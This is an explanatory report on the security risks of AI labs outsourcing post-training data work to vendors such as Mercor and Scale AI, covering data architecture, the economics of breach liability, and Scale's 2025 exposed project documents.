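# Security risk in outsourced AI training: who chooses the architecture and who pays for a breach

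## What AI labs outsource, and who decides how it is protected

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, buy much of their training material and some of their testing from outside firms. They run the large-scale computation themselves and mostly buy human judgment, such as a lawyer's answer to a contract question, a doctor's grade on a diagnosis, or practice software in which a model learns to do office work. The sellers, called data vendors, usually store this work, the labs' instructions and the workers' personal records on systems the vendors designed themselves. An attacker who breaks in may be able to steal secrets from several labs and identity documents from thousands of people at once, though neither the labs nor the workers had much say in how the vendor built its systems.

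### The parties

After a model has learned from a very large body of text, the lab trains it further on smaller, more targeted material. This stage is called post-training, and the lab decides what work it needs from experts. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), an investment-research profile of the vendor of that name, lists what labs want these experts to do: evaluate a model's outputs, write preference data (judgments of which of two answers is better), red-team the model (deliberately try to make it misbehave) and build reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program with tasks and an automatic checker, where the model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score.

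The data vendor finds the people and organizes the work. Mercor began in 2023 as an automated staffing agency for software engineers and now places doctors, lawyers and engineers with labs. Scale AI, an older vendor, sold 49% of itself to Meta for $14.3 billion in 2025. Surge AI has more than a million labelers and experts and has helped train Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Turing uses its pool of technical workers to sell model training and synthetic data, according to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Handshake turned a job site for college graduates into a similar business. Vendors also hire one another, so a lab that signs with one vendor can have a second one handling part of its work. In early 2024, Scale went to Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*.

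The vendor relies on its own software suppliers, which include cloud hosts, chat and video services, and open-source libraries (free code that engineers build into their own programs). Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor traced its 2026 breach to malicious code planted in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The lab normally has no contract with these suppliers and may not know that its vendor uses them.

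The last group is the contractors who write and grade the data. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor alone says it has more than five million experts in its network. Contractors must hand over their documents to get work, but nobody consults them about the databases that store those documents.

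### What a vendor holds

Much of the material a vendor holds is the product itself: written examples, preference judgments, environments, and the rubrics that reviewers or automatic checkers use to grade answers. If it is stolen, the harm is that a rival can train on it without paying. The lab still has its copy, though, and the loss is roughly limited to what the work cost to make.

To get useful data, a lab has to tell the vendor what it wants, and detailed project instructions can reveal which skills the lab's model lacks, which behavior the lab rewards, and what it plans to improve next. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warns that the Mercor breach may have exposed how labs manage product development, but adds that outsiders do not know how much of that material leaked. A lab cannot make this information secret again once it leaks, and can only guess at the financial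 loss.

Contractors' own records can include identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and recorded interviews. These records can expose a contractor's face and voice, which cannot be replaced after a breach the way a bank account can.

Some of the people in a vendor's files have never dealt with the vendor. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has been looking for failed or acquired startups that will sell their internal records, including code, emails, Google Drive files, recordings of Zoom meetings and Slack chats between former employees. Files can also come from contractors who keep their day jobs. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but conceded that "there are things that happen". An employer whose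 files reach a vendor this way has no relationship with the vendor and no reason to think it needs one.

### Why labs buy outside, and how much

Invisible Technologies, which builds environments for labs, argues that labs' main shortage is expertise. A lab can buy more computing power, and its engineers can build environments for coding and mathematics, which they understand. But they cannot say what a correct fund-accounting report contains or where experienced controllers would disagree about it. Invisible has a commercial interest in this argument, but labs' hiring needs are consistent with it. A lab might want two hundred tax accountants for six weeks and none afterward, and Kim notes that traditional recruiters take months to find specialists.

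The market for outsourced AI training has grown quickly. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. The Information also reported that Handshake's AI-training revenue reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Snorkel AI, another supplier, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September, according to Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

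Gross revenue overstates what these companies have to spend, because most of it goes to the contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Mercor documents, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, and Mercor's gross margin at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor has to pay for engineers, offices and security out of what remains.

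The sums are modest for the labs. Invisible Technologies cites a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on environments. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about forty times the $1 billion for environments. A lab could probably absorb a noticeably higher price for better-protected data, while a vendor that paid for the protection itself would immediately notice the expense.

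Competing labs also buy from the same vendors, so one vendor's systems can hold work that rival companies would never willingly show each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all among Mercor's top customers. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans an office in Asia partly to win Chinese model developers. The founders of two rival vendors, micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized Mercor for such sales, and Mercor's chief executive has rejected the accusation that the company helps clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

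### Shared and separated architecture

How much a single intrusion exposes depends on the vendor's architecture, including where data is stored, who can access it, and what separates one customer's work from another's.

Suppose a vendor serves five labs, A to E, with twenty projects each. In a shared architecture, all hundred projects sit in one cloud account. One database holds the tasks and answers, with a column that records which lab owns each row. One file store holds the instruction documents, one login system admits staff and contractors, and one set of keys lets the vendor's programs read everything. Permission settings normally keep lab A's contractors out of lab B's projects, but an intruder who steals an administrator's key can bypass those settings and read all five labs' work in the database.

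In a separated architecture, the vendor runs five accounts, each with its own storage, credentials and network. An intruder who steals the key to lab C's account gets lab C's twenty projects, but has to break into the other accounts separately to reach the rest.

In practice, separation is rarely complete. Contractors move between labs, so a vendor tends to keep their identity and payment records in one shared store, however it stores project data. If all five accounts install the same software library, a malicious update can reach all five on the same day. Separation limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen credential, but it does much less against a flaw that the vendor has copied into every account. Many vendors presumably mix the two designs, for example by giving a demanding customer separate storage while all customers share a login system.

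Separation also means the vendor must pay for five databases, five sets of backups and logs, and the engineers who maintain them. Onboarding slows down because someone must build and check a new set of systems before the first contractor can start, and vendors compete on speed. Staff and tools also become harder to reuse. A project manager who works for both A and B needs two sets of credentials, and the vendor may not be able to use a quality checker tuned on A's data for other clients.

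Reuse is a large part of what vendors sell. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced Mercor's latest funding round, Foody (2026) wrote that labs and corporate customers draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure, and that lessons from one group improve the work for the other. This does not establish that their data is stored together, since a vendor can run separate copies of one system, but it does give the vendor good reasons to limit the separation between customers. Invisible Technologies says that an environment licensed to one lab alone costs four to five times as much as one that any lab can license. That premium is the price of keeping rivals away from the training material, not the cost of a separate database, but it gives some idea of how much a vendor can gain by selling the same work repeatedly.

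### Who chooses, and who can get hurt

The table sets out the usual division of decisions when the work runs on the vendor's own systems.

| Choice | Who normally makes it | Who can suffer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: where data sits, and whether customers share a system | The vendor | Every lab on the system, contractors, people who appear in the data |
| Access: who can open which files, and with what credentials | The vendor, within whatever rules the lab's contract sets | The labs whose files are within reach, contractors |
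| Software libraries: which outside code the systems run | The vendor's engineers, often with no customer reviewing the choice | Labs and contractors, through a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or a supplier they rely on) |
| Worker monitoring: time trackers, screenshots, recorded interviews | The vendor, sometimes because a lab wants proof of hours or identity | Contractors first, and also labs or other employers whose material was on the screen |

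Labs pick the vendor and decide how much a brief reveals. They can also require contractors to work on the lab's own platform, in which case the lab makes several of these choices itself. But a lab that only sends a brief and receives data leaves the design to someone else.

Economists call the costs in the right-hand column externalities, meaning costs that a decision puts on someone other than the decider. If a vendor saves $1 million by putting five labs on one system, and an intruder then takes secrets from all five, the vendor keeps the saving while the labs bear most of the loss. The lab and the vendor are also principal and agent. The lab, as principal, commissions work from the vendor, its agent, and the two have different interests and knowledge. This can lead to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken.

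The data trade has already had this problem with quality. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that went down a chain of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was done carefully, and the rest was padding. Buyers now run ablation experiments to test what each vendor's data adds to a model, and they ban vendors whose data fails. Security has no equivalent test. If one vendor uses a shared system and another uses a separated one, their data can be equally good, and the lab will see no difference until somebody breaks in.

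The thesis to test is that vendors choose shared architecture more often than they would if they bore all the losses from a breach. They could do this without acting in bad faith. A simpler explanation is that young companies growing this fast build one system because it is quickest, and never get around to dividing it. The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. A financial penalty should work on a vendor that has weighed the risks, but a vendor that never considered the question may respond better to a customer who demands a particular design before work starts.

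One objection to the thesis is that vendors bear a good part of the cost of a breach because they lose customers. Mercor depends on a few very large buyers, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of the 2026 breach. The pause was still in force in July, according to 茄子. Customers also reportedly stopped working with Scale AI in June 2025, the month Meta invested in it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Their departure followed a change of ownership rather than a breach, but it suggests that labs can feasibly switch vendors.

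Mercor still did well after losing Meta's business. By June its revenue was running at an annual rate of $2 billion. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July the company was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October. In November it announced $750 million of new funding at that valuation. Mercor is one company in a booming market and might have been worth more without the breach, so these figures don't establish how large the penalty was, but they do show that a vendor can survive it. The penalty also doesn't undo the harm to others. A lab that moves its business elsewhere does not get its secrets back, and a contractor whose passport scan was stolen gains nothing from Meta's departure.

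## Why a vendor may choose the cheaper shared design: a model with numbers

A vendor that loses customers after a breach has some reason to keep each customer's work separate, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on how the vendor's own losses compare with the cost of separation. The example below compares the two using invented figures, which are round to make the arithmetic easy to check. It can't show how any real vendor behaves, but it shows which quantities matter and how large a remedy has to be.

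### One vendor, five labs

Suppose a vendor serves five labs. Each year there is a 5% chance that an intruder breaks in, with equal likelihood of entering through any lab's project. If the labs share an architecture, the intruder reaches all five labs' material, but if their systems are separate, the intruder reaches only the material of the lab whose project was the entry point. Each exposed lab loses $40 million, and the vendor loses $10 million per exposed lab in clean-up and lost business. Running separate systems costs the vendor $6 million a year more than running a shared one.

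Multiplying each loss by 5% gives the expected loss, which is the yearly average over a very long run.

| Expected yearly cost, $ million | Shared | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' losses | 10 | 2 |
| Vendor's own losses | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra cost of separation | 0 | 6 |
| Vendor's total | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Total for vendor and labs | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Separation would cost the vendor $6 million and save $10 million a year, of which $2 million would go to the vendor and $8 million to the labs. The vendor keeps the shared system because, even counting every loss that falls on it, it would spend more on separation than it would save.

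The vendor chooses a design that leaves the group worse off only when separation costs between $2 million and $10 million a year. Below $2 million, the vendor would separate its systems without prompting. Above $10 million, separation would be a waste even if one company owned the vendor and all five labs. So the fact that a vendor shares its systems doesn't prove that it shares too much.

The labs could pay the vendor for the design they want. The vendor needs at least $4 million a year to make up its shortfall, and the labs gain $8 million. At a price of $5 million, the vendor comes out $1 million ahead and the labs $3 million. Architecture approval, a customer's right to set or approve the vendor's design, amounts to the same bargain, because the labs insist on separation and the vendor raises its price. The bargain can still fail because the labs can't easily check whether the vendor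 delivered the design, and because five competing labs have to agree to buy it.

### Making the vendor pay for a breach

A penalty avoids the need to see the design. Suppose the contracts make the vendor pay x million dollars for every lab that an intrusion exposes. Separation keeps four labs out of the intruder's reach, so the vendor will separate if

0.05 × 4 × (10 + x) ≥ 6,

which means that x must be at least 20. The penalty can be half of what each lab loses, because the vendor's own $10 million already does part of the work.

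Economists who study outsourced security also favor tying payment to results. Ding and Yurcik's *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* models a client that hires an outside firm to run its defenses and cannot see how hard the firm works. The best contract pays the firm more after good results and less after bad ones, and carries these adjustments into later periods. If the client can watch the work, a flat fee is best because pay no longer has to motivate effort. In *Dynamic Contract Design for Systemic Cyber Risk Management of Interdependent Enterprise Networks*, Chen, Zhu and Başar (2019) add a network in which trouble spreads between machines, and find that more connected networks call for stronger incentives. The hired manager in their model takes the connections as given, whereas a data vendor creates them.

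However, the labs cannot infer which design the vendor built from a year without an intrusion, because in the example an intruder gets in during 5% of years under either design. The vendor's incentive depends entirely on a rare event and on the labs learning of it. *Outsourcing Information Security* examines the common arrangement in which one provider both prevents and detects breaches, and finds that it gives the provider a significant disincentive to detect them. A data vendor that monitors its own systems has a similar reason not to look hard for intrusions. If the labs learned of only half the intrusions, the penalty would have to double to $40 million per exposed lab. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the general rule, which is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer is held liable for the harm.

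A penalty on the vendor also does nothing about the labs' carelessness. A lab decides how much its briefs reveal, and it may leave old accounts open after a project ends. If the vendor pays for every breach, the lab has less reason to be careful about either. This is double moral hazard, in which each side can take less care without the other noticing. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) proves that the usual two-party contract, in which the provider refunds money after a breach, cannot make both sides take proper care. Adding a payment to an outsider after a breach doesn't fix this. The paper does give a contract that works if a provider has at least two clients, in which payments among all of them depend on who suffered a breach. For the data trade, that would mean OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signing one agreement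 with a vendor and paying one another after some intrusions, which is hard to imagine.

A later proposal, by Hui, Ke and colleagues in *Bilateral liability-based contracts in information security outsourcing*, needs only two parties. It uses the legal idea of negligence, under which someone who took proper care owes nothing. The contracts lead both sides to take the best possible care, provided somebody can verify after the breach how much effort each side made. The researchers oppose making providers bear the whole loss because the client's effort matters too, according to a summary by their university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2021).

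A negligence rule should work fairly well for architecture, because an investigator can usually find out whether five customers' files were in one database. The investigator may struggle more to establish how carefully an engineer read the security logs.

### A vendor that cannot pay

All of these contracts assume that the vendor can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a liable party can't. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000, because either one would take everything the person has. Liability above $30,000 therefore has no effect on how much care the person takes.

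Suppose our vendor can lose at most $60 million before it fails, counting both penalties and its own losses. The contracts set the $20 million penalty derived above. An intrusion into the shared system should now cost the vendor 5 × $30 million, or $150 million, but the vendor loses only the $60 million it has. An intrusion into one separated system costs $30 million, which it can pay. Separation therefore saves it

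0.05 × (60 − 30) = $1.5 million a year.

Without any penalty, separation saved the vendor $2 million a year. The penalty makes this vendor slightly less willing to separate, because it adds $20 million to the vendor's bill for a breach under the separated design and only $10 million under the shared one. A bigger penalty won't help, because even if every intrusion bankrupted the vendor, its expected loss would be 5% of $60 million, or $3 million a year, which is half of what separation costs.

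This backfiring happens because separation limits the damage from an intrusion without making one less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest explain the difference with a ship. Better navigation equipment lowers the chance of a wreck, while lifeboats, like separation, reduce the harm once it happens. They prove that for precautions of this second kind, the injurer takes either proper care or none. It takes proper care only if it can pay at least the harm that would remain after taking care, plus the cost of care divided by the chance of an accident. In the example, that is $30 million + $6 million/0.05, or $150 million. A vendor with $149 million therefore keeps everything in one system, just as a vendor with $60 million does.

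A vendor that chooses the shared design may still spend heavily on preventing intrusions, or even overspend, because it stands to lose everything in a breach. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and DeGeest, 2003) shows that such overspending happens only with precautions that lower the chance of an accident. A lab might therefore see a vendor's excellent intrusion-prevention tools and large security team and wrongly conclude that the vendor has also divided its customers' data. A liability cap, a contractual ceiling on what one party can recover from the other, can weaken the incentive to divide the data just as limited assets can, even if the vendor is rich.

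A negligence rule works somewhat better. If the vendor owes the penalty only when its systems were shared, a separated breach costs it $10 million instead of $30 million, and separation saves the poor vendor 0.05 × (60 − 10), or $2.5 million. That is more than it would save with no penalty, and the assets the vendor needs fall from $150 million to $130 million. Shavell also found that negligence gives stronger incentives, because proper care frees the injurer from liability entirely. For this vendor, though, the saving is still less than half of what separation costs.

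Shavell considers several other ways to deal with injurers who can't pay for the harm they cause. A customer could require a minimum level of assets, but that would shut out firms that could easily afford the *expected* harm. In the data trade, it would also favor the largest vendors, which already hold work from the most labs. The law can extend liability to a related party that has money and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. A third option is to require the injurer to buy insurance.

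In the example, insurance can make separation worth its cost to the vendor. If an insurer covers the $20 million penalties and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $5 million a year for the shared system (0.05 × 5 × 20) and $1 million for the separated one. By separating, the vendor saves $4 million in premiums and $2 million of its own losses, which together cover the $6 million cost. The vendor also never has to find $150 million to pay for a breach. The labs would have to require the policy, because a vendor with $60 million that keeps its systems shared won't buy it voluntarily. Its expected loss is $3 million without insurance and $7.5 million with it.

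The insurer also has to know which design it is covering. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce care if they can't. If both designs carry the same premium, the vendor again has only its own $2 million to save. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) lists hidden behavior and the difficulty of pricing copied data among the main obstacles to such policies.

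The table compares what separation saves the vendor under each arrangement. The vendor separates only if the figure reaches $6 million.

| Arrangement | Vendor that can pay everything, $ million | Vendor that can lose at most $60 million, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 2 |
| $20 million per exposed lab, whatever the design | 6 | 1.5 |
| $20 million per exposed lab, only if systems were shared | 7 | 2.5 |
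| $20 million per exposed lab, with compulsory insurance priced by design | 6 | 6 |
| $20 million per exposed lab, with compulsory insurance at one price for all | 2 | 2 |

### Checking before anything goes wrong

The labs can inspect the vendor's systems before a breach occurs. Suppose they pay for separation, but the vendor leaves everything on one system. The vendor avoids the $6 million cost and accepts $2 million more in expected losses, so it gains $4 million a year by cheating. If the labs have a 25% chance each year of discovering this, the penalty must exceed $4 million divided by 0.25, or $16 million, to deter cheating.

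Even the vendor with $60 million can pay that. An audit right, a contractual right to inspect the vendor's systems and records, can therefore influence vendors that breach penalties cannot, because inspections can catch a cheat far more often than intruders do. If the chance of discovery fell to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million, which is more than this vendor could pay. To deter it, the labs need a chance of discovery of at least about 7%.

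The labs also have to pay for inspection. They gain $8 million from separation and have to pay the vendor at least $4 million for it, which leaves at most $4 million a year for inspection.

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies how a buyer should combine payment with random checks. The supplier decides how much effort to put into its product and, separately, whether to take a costly safety step. The buyer can judge the product but can't see whether the supplier took the safety step, much as a lab can test a vendor's data but can't see how the vendor stores it. The buyer pays the supplier a fixed share of the product's value, or nothing if an accident happens. It can also send an inspector, who learns only whether the supplier took the safety step.

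If accidents are rare enough, no share of the value will persuade the supplier to take the safety step without inspections. The cut-off probability is the cost of the step divided by the highest expected value of the work. With the example's 5% risk and $6 million cost, payment alone fails whenever the work is worth less than $120 million a year. The model assumes that the safety step removes the danger completely, which makes payment look more effective. Separation doesn't remove it completely, so a lab would find it harder to do without inspections than this figure suggests.

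Fallah and Jordan also find that when inspections become more expensive, the buyer should inspect less and pay the supplier more. If the buyer has a limited inspection budget and enough suppliers, identical except that half cost more to inspect, its best plan is to inspect none of the costlier half. They note that suppliers could therefore earn more by making themselves hard to inspect. A vendor with a tangled system and poor documentation might get the same benefit unintentionally.

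Their model has one buyer and many suppliers. Several labs that share a vendor have an additional problem, because each can hope that another will pay for the inspection.

### When each lab waits for the others

Each lab's hope that the others will pay can also prevent any deal. In the shared system, each lab has a 5% yearly chance of losing $40 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Separation reduces the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $0.4 million. A single lab therefore gains $1.6 million, less than the $4 million the vendor needs to rebuild its systems. Three labs could split the cost at about $1.33 million each and all still benefit, but each would prefer that the others pay. Labs may also be unwilling to discuss their suppliers with competitors.

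A lab can act alone if the vendor sells separate systems one at a time. Each system costs $1.2 million, a fifth of the $6 million, and the first lab to leave the shared system gains $1.6 million, so it will buy one. Its departure makes the shared system a little safer for the remaining labs, because an intruder who enters through the departed lab's projects can no longer reach them. A second lab would therefore gain $1.2 million by leaving, which only just covers the price. A third would gain only $0.8 million, so it would stay. Individual purchases could thus stall with three or four labs still on one system, even though separating all five is best for the group.

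*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a similar pattern with vaccines, where each person who gets vaccinated gives everyone else less reason to. In its main example, by contrast, an airline that screens luggage gives another airline more reason to screen, because unscreened bags may transfer between them. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb, a bomb does 1,000 units of damage, and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, screening saves 100, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a bomb arrives from it anyway, so screening saves only 80. Both airlines may therefore screen, or neither may, and in either case neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

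They find that computer networks are worse, because an intruder who gets into one machine may be able to compromise all the others. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one's own approaches zero. A lab on a shared vendor system faces a mild version of this problem. If it could stop every intrusion through its own projects, its risk would fall only from 5% to 4%. That reduction would be worth $0.4 million to the lab, while the other four labs would gain a total of $1.6 million without paying anything. In a separated architecture, the lab would receive the whole benefit of its own precautions.

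Kunreuther and Heal suggest taxes, regulation or an industry association that refuses to deal with members who don't take precautions. For example, airlines could refuse transferred bags from carriers that don't screen them. Labs could similarly agree not to send work to any vendor with shared storage. This would solve the problem of who pays, because every lab's price would rise together.

A common rule can also change how many labs use one vendor. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models a security provider with several clients and finds that a mandatory requirement makes the provider work harder but also leads it to take on more clients. If the requirement covers general diligence but not architecture, a single intrusion could then reach more companies. Growth also widens the conflict between the vendor's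 interests and the labs' in the example. With ten labs and the same 5% risk, separation would cost $12 million, save the vendor $4.5 million and save the labs $18 million.

### If the numbers were different

The assumption that separation leaves the total chance of an intrusion at 5% is doubtful. It is reasonable if an attacker has picked this vendor and will get into one account or another, but less so if each extra account is one more that somebody might leave unsecured. If each of the five separate systems had its own 5% risk, the vendor should expect 0.25 exposed labs a year, the same as with the shared system, but at least one lab would suffer a breach in about 23% of years instead of 5%. Separation would only make it very unlikely that all five labs lost their secrets at once.

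In that case the vendor would be right to refuse to pay $6 million, unless simultaneous losses did additional harm. The $20 million penalty would even give the vendor with $60 million a strong reason to share, since its expected yearly loss would be about $7.5 million with five separate systems and $3 million with one shared system. The true figure for the risk is presumably somewhere in between. Separation remains worthwhile for the group as long as the yearly risk to each separate system stays below 2.6%.

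The example also ignores flaws common to all five systems, and separation doesn't reduce losses from those. If more than 40% of all intrusions exploit such flaws, the $10 million joint saving falls below $6 million and the vendor and labs are better off with the shared design. The example doesn't count harm to contractors either. Adding it wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case for separation, because contractors' records may sit in one shared store under either design.

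Lost business could remove the conflict altogether. If each exposed lab cost the vendor $30 million instead of $10 million, separation would save the vendor 0.05 × 4 × 30, or $6 million, and it would choose separation without a contract requiring it. At the gross margin of about 33% reported for Mercor in the second quarter of 2026, $30 million of lost profit corresponds to roughly $90 million of lost revenue. Makers of foundation models brought Mercor more than $550 million in the first half of the year, so losing one large lab could plausibly cost it that much, though separating the systems of such a large vendor would probably also cost more than $6 million. But the loss is only that large if the lab stays away and the vendor can't sell the same experts' time to somebody else. Mercor's growth after Meta's pause suggests that a vendor often can resell that time in a booming market.

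## Scale AI's publicly readable project documents, 2025

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been running customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Several of Scale's largest customers left around the same time. The best-documented departures came before the article, and Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale explains them better than the exposed documents do.

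### What anyone with a link could read

Reporters at Business Insider read thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs from Scale's work for large technology companies. The open files included confidential material from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and outsiders could edit some of them, according to Ticong's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025).

The Google material included at least seven instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. They described what Google thought was wrong with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and how contractors should fix it. One problem was Bard's trouble with complex questions. Other files showed that Google had used ChatGPT, a rival's product, to improve Bard. For xAI, the reporters found a list of 700 prompts, on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse, meant to improve a chatbot's conversation. Meta's files linked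 to audio clips of good and bad speech prompts, which suggested how expressive Meta wanted its voice products to sound.

The Google manuals were old, though. Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024, so a competitor reading them in June 2025 would have learned mostly about problems with a previous generation of models.

The contractors' information doesn't go out of date in the same way. Publicly readable spreadsheets held workers' names and private email addresses. One, titled "Good and Bad Folks", sorted dozens of people into good workers and suspected cheats. Another named almost 1,000 people whom Scale had banned by mistake, and others recorded individuals' earnings and pay disputes. These records are less dangerous than a stolen passport scan, but someone wrongly listed as a cheat can't easily find out who saw the list.

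### Why open links suited Scale

The owner of a Google Doc can restrict it to named accounts or open it to anyone who has the link. The link contains a random string too long to guess, so an open document stays private only if nobody shares the link. A contractor can paste the link into a chat group or keep it after leaving the project. Documents also link to one another, so one forwarded link may lead to several more files.

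Five current and former contractors told Business Insider that publicly readable project documents were widespread at Scale, and contractors said they made the work run more smoothly. A project manager could post one link, and a thousand people could be reading the instructions within minutes. Limiting access to named accounts requires someone to add each new contractor, remove each one who leaves, and deal with those who signed up with one email address and work from another.

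Scale hasn't published what controlled access would have cost, so this rough estimate uses invented staffing figures. If 200 of a project's 1,000 contractors leave each week and 200 others join, and each permission change takes two minutes, the 400 changes take about 13 hours a week, or a third of one employee's time. Fifty such projects would need about 17 full-time staff, who would cost $1.7 million a year at $100,000 each. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's annualized revenue was $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, so the extra staff would have cost about 0.1% of that.

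Delays in granting access could have cost more than the staff. If the contractors work 20 hours a week and each newcomer waits one working day for access, the project loses 800 of its 20,000 weekly hours, or 4%. Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires many of its contractors, pays by the task, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Scale would therefore not have paid for most of the waiting, but its customers would have received their data later.

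Software could have removed most of both costs. Scale already needed a list of who was on each project in order to assign tasks and pay people. A program could copy that list into a mailing group every hour, and Google Docs can restrict a file to the members of a group. A few engineers could probably build this in a few months, which is a much smaller job than building a separated architecture.

Restricting the files to named accounts would not have kept out everyone who shouldn't have seen them. Futurism, summarizing an Inc. magazine investigation, reports that weak vetting let large numbers of spammers into Scale's projects for Google, where they collected money for bogus work. A spammer with an approved account could read a restricted manual as easily as an honest contractor. But with named accounts, Scale could have closed the spammer's account afterward and checked which files that person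 had opened.

The labs could also have found the problem themselves by opening a project link in a browser without signing in. In the worked example, by contrast, a vendor can take less care because the labs can't see its systems. Business Insider's reporters read 85 documents without any audit right. Either the labs never checked, or they knew about the open links and tolerated them because they wanted the work done quickly.

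### Scale's response and the missing evidence of harm

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. Briefly's *Dealmaking in the AI age is tricky* reports that Business Insider's article gave no indication of a breach and that Scale locked the documents down after the article appeared. No lab has publicly shown that a competitor used the material, and no contractor is known to have lost money because of the exposure.

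This is weaker reassurance than it would be for a restricted system, because Google Docs doesn't identify visitors who haven't signed in. Scale would have struggled to tell a contractor from a competitor, and a thief who copied a manual would have had no reason to leave a trace. Security specialists whom Business Insider consulted were more concerned about attacks the open files made possible, such as impersonating a contractor or planting malicious software in a file that contractors trusted. An outsider could also have changed the grading rules in an editable instruction document, and contractors would have produced bad data until somebody noticed.

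The possible losses fell mostly on companies and contractors who hadn't chosen the open links. Google, Meta and xAI risked losing secrets, and contractors' pay and alleged misconduct were publicly visible. The open links had saved Scale administrative work, but it had to deal with the investigation, the bad publicity and any resulting loss of business.

Scale's quick response also suggests that better protection was affordable. An administrator can turn off public links across a company's Google account with one setting, although arranging access for every contractor afterward takes longer. Scale could hardly have given up open links so fast if its business had depended on them.

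### The customers who were already leaving

About two weeks before Business Insider's article, Meta agreed to buy a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Scale's other large customers had been giving it unreleased model outputs, grading rubrics and hints about future products, and now a competitor partly owned it. Sacra thinks this is why they moved sensitive work elsewhere. A lab could want to leave for that reason even if Scale had restricted access to every document.

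The timing also makes it less likely that the documents caused clients to leave. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) was published on June 19, several days before the article about the documents. OpenAI said it had begun winding down the work before the Meta deal and that Scale supplied only a small part of its data. Sacra dates the start of the wind-down to shortly after the deal, but neither account attributes it to the documents. News that Google planned to leave was also out by mid-June. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra.

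In July Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. OODA Loop quotes a memo in which Jason Droege, Wang's successor, blamed excessive bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand". That phrase could refer to customers leaving over Meta, to customers leaving over security, or to neither. Briefly reports that five months after the Meta deal, Scale denied that its business was declining and said its current quarter was on track to be its biggest.

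Isolating the effect of the exposure would require customers that didn't compete with Meta, stayed through the ownership change and then left after reading about the documents, and no such group is publicly known. The ownership change and the exposure may also have reinforced each other, since a lab already nervous about Meta seeing its instructions would have had more reason to worry once it learned that anyone could. The exposure may have cost Scale anything from almost nothing to a substantial part of the business it lost that summer.

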